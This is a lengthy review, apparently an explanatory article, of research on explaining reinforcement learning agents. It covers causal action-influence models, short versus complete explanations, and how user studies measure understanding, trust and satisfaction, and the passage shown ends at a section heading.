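# Abstract and detailed explanations of reinforcement learning agents: what helps users understand

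## What makes an explanation of an agent abstract or detailed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a building, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Agents can become very good at a task without anyone, including their developers, being able to say why they act as they do. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain their behaviour. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers in the field.

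An explanation of why a robot has just driven to its charger could give only the robot's goal, or every intermediate effect, motor command and probability that bears on the choice. It is unclear which would help a person understand the robot better. The phrase "more detailed" is also ambiguous, because researchers have used it for several quite different changes to an explanation.

### How an agent learns to act, and why it has no reasons to give

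The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the learning problem as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The agent tries to maximize its total reward over the long run, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be the right one. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every state.

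Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. Its state is its battery level, its position and the destination of the parcel it holds, and it has three actions: charge, deliver and wait. Its designers set a reward of 10 for each parcel that arrives and −20 for each time the battery runs out and somebody has to fetch the robot. Everything else earns 0. The robot is now beside its dock with a parcel for the third floor and its battery at 30 percent. The trip usually takes about 35 percent of a full charge, so the robot would get there only three times in ten.

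To weigh early rewards against late ones, researchers usually multiply a reward by a discount factor, here 0.9, for each step of delay. Looking no further than this one parcel, and assuming that a full battery always suffices, the two serious options come out as follows:

- Deliver at once: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−20) = −11
- Charge, then deliver: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Charging has the highest figure, although charging itself earns no reward. Figures like these are called action values. Each is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy.

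A person can do this sum because someone has written down the probabilities, but the robot often has no such list. Much of the work on explanation concerns model-free agents, which *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as not explicitly learning how actions change the state or produce reward. These agents try actions and correct their estimates. After enough stranded trips, the robot's estimates are close to 9 for charging and −11 for leaving, so it charges. Those two numbers don't include the fact that a flat battery stops a robot in a corridor.

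This gets worse in larger problems, where there are too many states to list and developers replace the table of values with a neural network, so the values are encoded in its weights and can't be read directly. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) adds two difficulties specific to reinforcement learning. An agent makes a long series of connected decisions, so an explanation of one may have to refer to others. And since the agent learns from its own experience, there is usually no human-labelled data linking situations to actions that could supply the terms for an explanation.

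The reward does not explain the agent's behaviour by itself either. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that rewards are "merely numbers" and mean little to a listener until someone connects them to things in the world, such as parcels. It also observes that a policy alone cannot answer the question "why not?". Explaining why the robot did not leave at once requires knowing what would have happened if it had, and the policy specifies only what to do.

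### Causal explanations and mental models

An account of causes is still missing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, Miller (2017) starts from the philosopher David Lewis's definition: to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A causal explanation of an agent's action answers "why this action?" with causes and effects that connect the action to the agent's goal.

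Lewis's definition requires an explanation to give only some information about an event's causal history. The causal history of the robot's charging includes the building's wiring and the invention of the battery, but people who ask about the robot don't want to hear about either. In Miller's example, adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang. People select one or two causes, partly by contrast. They usually want to know why the robot is charging *rather than* setting off, and a good answer covers only the causes that make that difference. Miller even denies that a causal chain shown on a screen is an explanation. He calls it causal attribution, from which a listener may or may not construct an explanation. On this view, even a detailed explanation omits part of the causal history, though less than an abstract one does.

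Miller cites the psychologist Fritz Heider, who held that people want explanations because they are looking for a stable model of a person or thing, which they can use for prediction and control. This is now called a mental model. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) describes mental models as internal representations that people build from experience and use to understand, explain and predict. Its example is a novice who thinks that a computer remembers typed text once somebody presses "save". This model is crude, but the novice can use it to predict correctly that switching the computer off before saving will lose the work.

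Mental models of the delivery robot can differ in the same way. One colleague believes that the robot charges whenever its battery is low, and another that it charges whenever the battery will not cover the next trip. Both models fit what happened with the third-floor parcel. They lead to different predictions when the battery is again at 30 percent but the parcel is for the room next door. The first colleague expects the robot to charge, while the second correctly expects it to deliver. Researchers use such differences in a test called task prediction, in which people say what an agent will do next.

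### Five things that "detail" can mean

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainable agency* that there are many ways to describe how complex an explanation is and no consensus on any of them, before choosing one for their own work. In research on explaining agents, "detail" refers to at least five separate quantities.

How detailed an explanation is depends partly on how finely it divides actions and variables. The agent's designer makes this choice before anyone explains the agent. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an action can be as small as setting the voltage on a motor or as large as deciding to go to graduate school, and a state can consist of raw sensor readings or symbolic descriptions of objects in a room. The chapter's example robot, which collects empty cans, distinguishes only two battery levels, high and low. An explanation can keep the designer's units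 or change them. For example, it can replace "charging" with "backing into the dock, lining up the contacts and closing the circuit", or "low" with "enough for this floor but too little for the third". *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) varies the division by splitting each variable into two to seven levels. Finer division mostly made the explanations longer, but those with seven levels were shorter than those with six.

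Explanations also differ in how much of the causal chain they include. Suppose the robot charges its battery, the fuller battery extends its range to the third floor, and it can therefore deliver a parcel there. An explanation can include every step or go straight from the battery to the parcel. Madumal and colleagues derive their explanations from an action influence model, which is a causal graph with actions on its edges. They define a complete version with every link and a short version with only the first and last. Blom and colleagues consider an explanation more abstract if it contains fewer causes. Their system explains the conclusions of a logical reasoning program, such as that a ship was fishing illegally, and produces shorter versions by removing one type of causal information at a time.

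A third quantity is how far the explanation reaches into the agent's future. Even the shortest causal explanation usually mentions the goal, but a goal is an outcome, and an explanation can also include the actions still to come. *Distal Explanations* builds on what psychologists call an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. Water from a storm enables a patch of ice, and the ice causes an accident the next day. Charging, likewise, enables the trip to the third floor, and the trip gets the parcel there. (Psychologists use "distal" for a remote cause in the past. In this line of work the distal action lies ahead.)

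Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global explanation describes the whole policy. Saulières places explanations of a particular sequence of actions between the two. "The robot charges before any trip that its battery will not cover" is a global explanation. Because it applies to thousands of decisions, it contains nothing about the current parcel. Breadth has another drawback. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), summaries that group an agent's states into abstract ones often rest on a limited set of recorded runs and usually lack a formal check of how closely they match the agent's real decisions.

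Finally, an explanation may or may not give numbers. *Distal Explanations* codes explanations written by ordinary people, separating quantitative remarks (the best number of supply depots is two) from qualitative ones (the army has enough healthy soldiers). A number can be a fact about the world, such as a battery level of 30 percent. It can also be a probability, such as a three in ten chance that a trip succeeds, or the warning Wells and Bednarz quote from a military scouting robot that its image processing would miss armed gunmen "30% of the time". Other numbers, such as the values 9 and −11, come from the agent's own calculations, and a listener who does not know the scale of the rewards can do little with them.

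These quantities can move independently. Each of the following explanations of the delivery robot is detailed in some respect and abstract in most others.

| Explanation | Units | Causal chain | Later actions | Scope | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is backing into the dock, lining up its contacts and closing the circuit so that parcels arrive." | Fine | Goal only | None | One decision | None |
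| "Charging fills the battery, which extends the range as far as the third floor, where the parcel has to arrive." | Coarse | Complete | None | One decision | None |
| "It is charging, then it will make the trip, and then it will come back and charge again." | Coarse | None | Two | One decision | None |
| "Charging is worth 9 and leaving at once is worth −11." | Coarse | None | None | One decision | Yes |
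| "It charges first on four trips out of ten." | Coarse | None | None | Whole policy | Yes |

A finding about "detailed explanations" therefore applies to the kind of detail the researchers varied. In the experiment by Madumal and colleagues, the detailed version adds atomic actions, the small moves that make up a larger one, to the causal graph. In Blom and colleagues' work, the detailed version has more causes. *Distal Explanations* adds a later action. If one of these additions helps people and another does not, the two results do not conflict, and their average would not measure the effect of either addition. Splitting an action into small moves also adds links to the chain and words to the text, so an experiment meant to vary one quantity may well change two or three.

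Shortening an explanation can also make it false. Kulesza and colleagues use two terms from logic to distinguish this from leaving things out. Completeness is the extent to which an explanation covers the whole underlying system, and soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true. "It is charging so that parcels arrive" is incomplete but sound. "It charges whenever the battery is low" is the same length but false, as the example of the parcel for the room next door showed. When a short explanation misleads people, the cause may be what it simplified rather than its length.

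### Why more detail might help, and why it might not

According to Kulesza and colleagues, adding information to an explanation may help people build better mental models. But it also requires more attention, and users have limited time and interest.

The robot example shows why detail can help. Someone who knows only that the robot charges so that parcels arrive can't predict what it will do with a weak battery and a short trip, because they don't know that its decision depends on range. The whole chain includes that detail, so someone who has heard it can work out what the robot will do. Blom and colleagues report a similar argument from the philosopher Thomas Blanchard, that an explanation can be too abstract to show which intervention would have changed the outcome.

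Madumal and colleagues warn that a complete chain from a large causal graph risks overwhelming the listener. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) say that transparency was never meant to convey all of a system's capabilities and reasoning. Miller thinks complete explanations place too great a cognitive burden on people. He considers the objection that causal chains inside AI models are often much shorter than those of real-world events and may be manageable, especially as pictures. He replies that size is only part of the problem, because people seem to handle contrasts more easily than full explanations, even short ones.

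People differ in how much effort they will put into understanding an explanation. Kulesza and colleagues cite a theory, the Attention Investment Model, which holds that people will work through a demanding explanation if they expect the benefit to exceed the time spent and the risk of getting nothing for it. A technician who has to repair the delivery robot may gladly read a page about its docking routine, but a visitor waiting for it to clear the corridor will not.

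Both expectations could be right, but about different details. The contacts and the charging circuit take up attention without helping anyone predict the robot's next trip, whereas the robot's range takes only a few words to state and is enough to predict it. Blom and colleagues discuss several philosophers who recommend a moderate level of abstraction for roughly this reason. These philosophers would keep whatever distinguishes one possible intervention from another and drop the rest, which requires knowing which distinctions the listener will need. Blom and colleagues also summarise Sara Aronowitz and Tania Lombrozo's argument that abstract explanations help people generalise, while concrete, story-like ones give them material for mentally simulating a situation. A person who has to predict an agent's next action in an unfamiliar state may need to do both.

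## How a causal model produces short and long explanations

Madumal and colleagues generate a long explanation from a causal graph of the agent's environment, then shorten it by a fixed rule. Their running example is an agent that plays a simplified match of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each side constructs buildings, trains troops and tries to destroy the other. The agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train troops and attack. Nine variables describe its state, including the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and troops.

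### Equations with actions attached

The graph extends the structural causal model, a formalism in which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl (2005) define causes and explanations. Such a model describes the world as a set of variables. Each endogenous variable has an equation that computes its value from other variables, while exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a robot that fetches coffee. Rain is exogenous, because no equation in the model determines the weather. Whether the user has coffee is endogenous, and its equation has two inputs:

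user has coffee = robot has coffee AND robot is with the user

An actual cause of an event is a set of variables, with their values, such that the event would not occur in some situation where those values were different. Here the cause is the pair of facts on the right-hand side. In this tradition, an explanation consists of the causes the listener does not already know. Someone who can see the robot standing at the desk needs to hear only about the coffee. An explanation can therefore be shorter when the listener knows more. Madumal and colleagues assume they know nothing about the listener, so they need another rule for shortening explanations.

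An ordinary structural causal model has one equation per variable and no special place for an agent's actions. An action influence model has a separate equation for each action that influences a variable, so its edges carry the names of actions. In the StarCraft graph, for example, the number of troops depends on supply depots and barracks only when the agent trains troops:

troops = f(supply depots, barracks), under the action "train troops"

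Variables with no outgoing edges are the reward variables. In StarCraft, these are the numbers of enemy units and enemy buildings the agent has destroyed.

Madumal and colleagues draw the graph by hand and learn the equations from data. While the agent trains, it stores each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state. A regression program draws random batches of these records and adjusts only the equations that belong to the recorded action. For example, a record in which the agent built a supply depot changes only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. With linear regression, that equation has an intercept and a slope. The equations can be rough because they are used to compare what happened with what might have happened, and the agent does not use them to plan.

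### What the short explanation keeps

To answer "why did the agent build a supply depot?", the program starts at the first variable that the action changes and follows the edges until it reaches the reward variables:

build supply depot → supply depots → troops → destroyed units and buildings

The complete explanation contains every variable on this path, with its current value. The minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable that the action changes, the variables immediately before the reward, and the reward variables. Madumal and colleagues note that this chain has no variables to omit, because the only middle variable, troops, comes immediately before the reward. The two explanations of this action are therefore identical.

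A longer chain shows what the rule does. This one is invented, and describes the delivery robot:

charge → battery level → range → floors within reach → parcels accepted → parcels delivered

- Complete: "Charging fills the battery, which extends the range, which brings the upper floors within reach, so the robot can accept more parcels and deliver more."
- Minimally complete: "Charging fills the battery, so the robot can accept more parcels and deliver more."

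On an ordinary day, either explanation is enough to predict that the robot will charge before it takes on a large load. The links that the short explanation omits matter when something interferes with them. If the lift breaks down, for example, extra range no longer lets the robot reach the upper floors, so a full battery is worth less than before and the robot may stop charging sooner. A listener can work this out from the complete explanation but not from the short one, which doesn't mention floors.

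The rule also removes a larger share of a long chain than of a short one. It drops two of the five variables in this chain, but it would drop seventeen from an unbranched chain of twenty, and the short explanation would still have only three parts.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) gives a long and a short explanation, both from a working system, of why an agent builds supply depots. The agent plays Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which it has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible and earns a reward of 1 for each. The complete explanation follows the effects over several steps. Immediately, the number of depots rises from 7 to 11 and money falls from 505 to 330. After two steps the agent has 3 barracks instead of 1, after three steps it has 6, and after four steps it has 6 marines, which bring a reward of 6. The text also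 has money "decrease" from 330 to 430, which is an error. The minimally complete explanation is that building depots will eventually raise the number of marines from 0 to 6, after four steps, for a reward of 6.

The short version does not explain why depots should lead to marines. In StarCraft, a player needs a depot before building barracks, marines come from barracks, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. The short version also omits the rise in depots, which the definition by Madumal and colleagues would include. The complete version has more links and more numbers, and it also includes the effects of actions that the agent has yet to take, such as building the barracks.

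Madumal and colleagues keep the end of the chain because they believe, citing the psychologists McClure and Hilton (1997), that the goal is the most important thing to mention when explaining an action. Since a reward is only a number, they use the variables just before it to represent the goal. These variables give only a long-term motive, so they also keep the action's first effect as the immediate reason for it.

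In an article subtitled "When preconditions are better explanations than goals", McClure and Hilton found, according to Miller, that people prefer the goal alone as an explanation of a normal, expected action, but not when the action depends on an unlikely precondition. In later work they found that preconditions also matter more when something blocks the action, as when Fred wants a coffee but doesn't have the money for it. McClure (2001), in *Constraints on equifinality*, concludes that people regard goals as better explanations only for events that the person can control.

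The middle links of an agent's causal chain are often preconditions, such as the barracks needed to produce marines. The minimally complete explanation leaves them out, even when they were the hardest part of the plan. If people judge agents as they judge Fred, leaving them out should work better for routine actions than for difficult or obstructed ones.

### "Why not build barracks?"

Miller quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that explaining why P happened rather than Q requires naming a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. A contrastive explanation applies this idea by comparing two causal chains and keeping only what differs.

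Suppose the StarCraft agent builds a supply depot and somebody asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers as follows:

1. It takes the current state: 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks, 22 troops, 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings.
2. It uses the structural equations to estimate the conditions under which building barracks would have been the best choice. The number of supply depots is now 3, and the other values are the same.
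3. It compares the minimally complete explanations of the two actions and discards whatever they share. This leaves 1 depot against 3.
4. It adds the reward variables of the action that the agent actually took, and fills in a sentence template.

The resulting sentence is that building a supply depot is "more desirable", in order "to have more Supply Depots", since the goal is to have more destroyed units and destroyed buildings. The template removed the numbers 1 and 3, which were in the causal model. Someone who knew them could predict that the agent will turn to barracks after two more depots, but "more" doesn't indicate when it will stop building depots.

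To answer "why not?", Yu and colleagues instead put the alternative action into the present state and simulate the next few steps, using their model of the environment and the agent's policy. They explain what would happen if the agent built barracks now, whereas Madumal and colleagues, with the 3 in their example, explain what would have to be true for the agent to prefer barracks. A person who asks "why not?" might want either answer, and the two support different predictions.

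### How well the equations predict the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested whether their equations could predict an agent's next action, because a causal model that can't do this is unlikely to help a person do it. They used six environments and agents trained with different algorithms. They used each equation to predict the next value of its variable, then measured the gap between the prediction and the actual value. They picked the action attached to the equation with the largest gap, reasoning that an agent close to the optimal policy will take the action with the biggest effect. They report the percentage of actions predicted correctly.

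| Environment | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Taxi (carrying passengers) | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| BipedalWalker (walking on two legs) | 4, continuous | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

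The percentages are not directly comparable because random guessing would be right half the time in CartPole but only a quarter of the time in StarCraft. The gap between those two results is therefore larger than it looks. Madumal and colleagues give no score for always guessing the agent's most frequent action, which could be high for an agent that mostly repeats one action. They attribute the good result in StarCraft to its clear causal structure, and the poor one in BipedalWalker to its continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint, which their model cannot handle accurately. Some of the errors may also come from the largest-gap procedure, which they call an approximation.

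Even so, linear regression picks the wrong action almost a third of the time in LunarLander and more than 40% of the time in BipedalWalker. The template would turn these models into sentences as fluent as the ones about StarCraft, so a reader could not tell the difference.

A poor model does more harm to "why not?" explanations than to "why?" explanations. A "why?" explanation takes its links from the hand-drawn graph and its values from the current state, so it can be correct even if the equations are bad. A "why not?" explanation relies on the equations for its contrast. If the equations had predicted 1 depot instead of 3, the barracks example would have had no contrast. Changing an explanation's length doesn't fix this, because a shorter one still relies on the same equations and a longer one adds more estimated values that may be wrong. Madumal and colleagues later tested explanations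 on 120 people, but they used StarCraft, where the equations predict best, so that experiment cannot show how well people do with explanations from a poor model.

### Learning the graph instead of drawing it

Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to supply the causal graph before their method can start. Saulières identifies the same shortcoming in the distal explanation model, which builds on their method. Madumal and colleagues argue that stating which variables affect which is much easier than writing the equations, and that data can be used to check the graph. This is plausible for nine variables in a well-known game, but less so for an environment that nobody understands well, where people would most need an explanation.

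Yu and colleagues learn the graph from the agent's experience. For each pair of a current variable and a variable one step later, a statistical test checks whether the first helps predict the second once all the other current variables, including the action, are known. If it does, the program draws an edge. The test accounts for the other variables because the agent's habits create misleading correlations. In Build-Marine, the agent always builds more depots as the game goes on. When Yu and colleagues skipped the tests, their system treated game time as a cause, and its causal chain implied that there were 4 depots because the game time was 140.

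The graph at this stage covers all actions together. A neural network then learns weights for how strongly each variable counts under each action, and the program drops the edges whose weights are too low for that action. The result is an action influence model. The method also works for continuous actions. In a small artificial environment where the true graph was known, the method recovered 99.3 percent of the causal dependencies. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0 percent, and using the weights without the tests recovered 90.0 percent.

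A learned graph can miss a real effect if the agent has too little experience of it. The graph for Build-Marine has no edge from workers to money, although more workers bring in more income. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent explored building workers too little to produce enough evidence of the effect. The graph is wrong about the game, but it may still describe the agent fairly, since the agent trained partly on simulations from this same model and so had little chance to learn that workers increase income.

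The method also requires a choice about detail before anyone writes an explanation. A sparser graph is usually easier to read and gives clearer explanations, but it predicts less accurately because each equation has fewer inputs. People still have to choose the variables. StarCraft's interface provides hundreds, too many for the tests, so Yu and colleagues picked six by hand. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, add that such tests are very slow and that edges tied to single actions become impractical when many units act at once.

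### Why the action is good, or why the agent chose it

*Distal Explanations*, which has the same lead author as the original work, raises the more basic objection that the structural equations describe the environment, not the policy. The explanations therefore give reasons why an action would be good, which may not be the reasons the agent chose it.

Suppose the delivery robot accidentally learned in training to charge whenever it passes its dock, even with the battery at 95 percent. An action influence model would still produce the explanation that charging gives the robot a fuller battery, which lets it deliver more parcels. Each causal link would be true, but none would explain why the robot stopped. The complete explanation would have the same fault as the short one, and its extra detail might make it more convincing.

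One reply is to explain a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the policy. *Distal Explanations* does this with a decision tree. Yu and colleagues offer a partial reply, since they can use the same model to train the agent and explain it. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) goes further and builds a causal model of the computation that produces the policy. Its variables can be the features of the state, the rewards, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, or the values of future states. A variable counts as a cause if changing it, perhaps together with other variables, would change the action.

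The delivery robot's earlier sums, 9 for charging and −11 for leaving at once, show the difference. If the penalty for a flat battery fell from 20 to 0, leaving at once would be worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is still less than 9. The robot would charge with no penalty at all, so the penalty alone does not cause the choice. The chance of completing the trip does. If that chance is *p*, leaving at once is worth

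10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20

and this exceeds 9 once *p* is above about 0.97. "It charges to avoid the penalty" names a real benefit of charging, but the decision doesn't depend on it.

A longer version of the paper under the same title, Nashed and Goldman (2022), ranks causes by a responsibility score. The score is higher when more of a variable's alternative values would change the action, and lower when other variables would have to change as well. In one test, a robot crosses a grid and will break down unless it gets repairs in time. It moves left. If it had gone directly to one of the goals, it would have broken down on the way. Being two steps from failure has the highest score, 0.85, followed by the robot's location at 0.68 and the ordinary ground it stands on at 0.60.

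In the same grid, when the robot loses 1 point for each repair, the rewards at two of the goals are causes of its move to the left. When it instead gains 2 points for each repair, one of these rewards stops being a cause, because the robot can stay at a repair spot and collect points indefinitely. Nashed and Goldman present this as a way to detect a badly specified objective. An explanation based only on the environment, such as "It goes for repairs because repairs prevent breakdowns", would be true in both cases and would not reveal the problem.

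Nashed and Goldman also asked 189 people to rank seven explanations of a simulated car's behaviour in three short clips. For each type of variable, people preferred explanations from the causal analysis to those from earlier, heuristic methods. They also preferred explanations based on state features to those based on rewards or probabilities. In one example, the heuristic explanation for moving to the right-hand lane was that the car was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that the car was 2 seconds from a collision there and that the right lane was empty. Because the causal explanation is both longer and more relevant, the ranking doesn't show whether people preferred it for its length or its relevance. The study also did not test whether it helped people predict the car's behaviour.

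This approach answers the objection fully only for some agents. The analysis of rewards and probabilities reproduces a standard planning calculation, which is exact for tasks with a fixed number of steps but requires rapidly more computation as tasks get larger. Model-free agents never perform that calculation. For them, the analysis of state features is easier to justify because it requires only the policy and a way to check which action it gives when a feature changes.

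## How understanding and explanation quality are measured

Nashed and Goldman's ranking of car explanations recorded only people's preferences. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the field relies too heavily on such opinions. Answers to opinion questions can depend on the wording and on who is answering. Researchers also often call an explanation successful because people rated it well, without testing whether it works for its intended audience and purpose. Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure an explanation's "actionability", its ability to change what people do.

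User ratings are worth collecting because researchers can compare them with performance to identify people who are confident but wrong. These people may be worse off than those who received no explanation. But researchers have not agreed on a set of measures, as Stumpf, Teso and Daly point out in their report on a 2025 seminar about evaluating explainable AI.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues test understanding by task prediction. Once people have finished reading explanations, they watch eight new ten-second clips and say what the agent will do next. Four clips show situations like those in training, with different values. The other four are new, and people have to combine causal chains from different training clips to get them right. A correct answer earns 2 points, "I don't know" earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, so the maximum is 16. Someone who has understood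 nothing can expect the following scores:

- Always answering "I don't know": 8 × 1 = 8
- Guessing among three actions: 8 × (1/3 × 2) ≈ 5.3
- Guessing between two actions: 8 × (1/2 × 2) = 8

An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* points on average, and abstaining earns 1, so answering raises the expected score only if *p* is above one half. Suppose two people would each be right 40 percent of the time, which is better than chance among three actions. Over eight questions, the one who always answers can expect 6.4 points, and the one who always abstains gets 8. The score therefore partly measures willingness to guess.

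To check whether abstentions affected the results, Madumal and colleagues also scored "I don't know" as 0. This hardly changed the group averages, which had ranged from about 8.5 to 10.9 and fell by at most 0.1, equivalent to about six abstentions in 960 answers. The score expected from guessing matters more, but it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether the three answer options included "I don't know". The lowest group average was well above that score if all three options were actions, but barely above it if one was "I don't know".

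Gyevnar and Towers consider the test easy to run and check, but awkward for agents with very many or continuous actions. It also reveals little about long plans, since an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal. An explanation that names the next action gives away the answer, which is a particular problem for explanations that include later actions. Anyone who has read "it is charging so that it can make the trip" knows what the delivery robot will do after charging, so researchers have to test such explanations in other situations.

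A correct prediction can also come from a wrong mental model. The colleague who thinks the robot charges whenever its battery is low will be right on most days. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) recommends asking people how confident they are and why they made each prediction, and choosing test cases for a clear reason.

Gyevnar and Towers also propose asking users what would have to change for the agent to act differently. This would be a better test than ordinary prediction of whether users understand intermediate causes, such as the robot's access to the upper floors.

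### Identifying the agent's goal

People can predict an agent's next move without knowing what it is working towards. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people recognise the goal. They used Ms. Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a short time after swallowing an energy pill. They trained agents with four different rewards:

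- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill and each ghost.
- Survive: +0.5 for each time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for each time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

Participants saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's decision, then chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The two middle columns below combine "confident" and "very confident" answers.

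| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct when confident | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
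| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident or very confident in 859 of the 1,600 answers, and about 38 percent of those were right. About 31 percent of the other answers were right, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. With the sentence, only 20.8 percent of "very confident" answers were right.

Ratings of understanding were no more reliable. The sentence was rated almost as highly as the video, although people who read it were 24 percentage points less accurate. The expected rewards came second in accuracy but last in the ratings, so ratings alone would have put them below two explanations that helped people less.

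The two explanations that covered the future did better than the two that covered only the next action. This suggests that seeing later steps helps people recognise a goal, but the explanations also differed in medium, and the video may have worked because people could watch the agent play. People who saw the 40 expected rewards identified "lose a life" 50.5 percent of the time and did little better than chance on the other goals. "Lose a life" is the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from a minus sign alone.

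When participants saw the highlighted picture, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for each goal differ from those the neural network uses. They also list weaknesses in their survey: it had only four questions per explanation and no attention checks along the way, and some participants found the task or the explanations confusing.

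### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

Many studies use a questionnaire from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) to measure explanation satisfaction, which the paper defines as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand a system. People rate how much they agree with statements about the explanation, such as that it "has sufficient detail" or "seems complete".

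To choose the scale's statements, Hoffman and colleagues showed nine drafts to 35 people at a meeting of researchers in the field. Many were confused by the statement that the explanation "contains irrelevant details". It was the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. The scale therefore measures directly whether an explanation has too little detail, but too much detail lowers the score only if it makes people feel less satisfied or less sure that they understand. Madumal and colleagues use four of the scale's ratings, for whether an explanation is understandable, satisfying, sufficiently detailed and complete. The last two concern having enough detail, which may favour longer explanations.

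Hoffman and colleagues also checked whether the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. Eight volunteers rated explanations of things like cruise control, giving the good ones an average of 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The bad explanations were sparse and contained both irrelevant details and false statements, so the test cannot show whether the scale detects irrelevant detail on its own.

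Measuring trust requires a separate questionnaire. Madumal and colleagues asked people whether they had confidence in the agent and found it predictable, reliable and safe. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combines the satisfaction scale with a trust scale that scores trust and distrust separately. The trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.6, so they were related but not exact opposites.

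Trust scores have to be interpreted alongside the agent's performance, because a good explanation of a bad agent should make people trust it less. When Madumal and colleagues found that their explanations did not significantly raise trust, they suggested that their agent might not be a trustworthy StarCraft player.

### Explanations without content

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested whether ratings distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They recruited people online to solve chess puzzles. During practice, a program recommended a move whenever someone made a mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw a "placebic" explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third saw an "actionable" one, such as "This forks the king and rook with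 your pawn." (A fork attacks two pieces at once.) Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. The researchers wrote the explanations, so the experiment tested how people respond to explanations, not how well a program generates them.

Each puzzle was scored as 1/√(moves × seconds), so two moves in 30 seconds would score 1/√60 ≈ 0.129.

| Group | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
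| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group given placebic (empty) explanations did significantly better than the group given none, but in the test it did significantly worse than the group given actionable explanations. A study that ended after practice would have made the placebic explanations look helpful. The actionable group's lead over the group without explanations was not significant.

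Shymanski and colleagues found no significant differences between the groups' ratings of their satisfaction with the practice, their satisfaction with the program, or how well the program explained its moves. They had expected even empty explanations to please people more than none. They suspect that the explanations annoyed people because most of the screen blurred each time one appeared.

The experiment shows that ratings can fail to reflect a difference that affects performance, but it doesn't show that people like any explanation they are given. With only about 30 people per group, a real difference in satisfaction could also have gone undetected. The analysis of test scores also left out 163 of 371 attempts because they were unfinished, took too long or contained too many mistakes. A disproportionate share of these may have come from people who had learned little.

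The useful kind of explanation helped because it named a pattern that people could look for in the next puzzle. Length doesn't account for its advantage, since both kinds were a single short sentence.

### Transparent or selective

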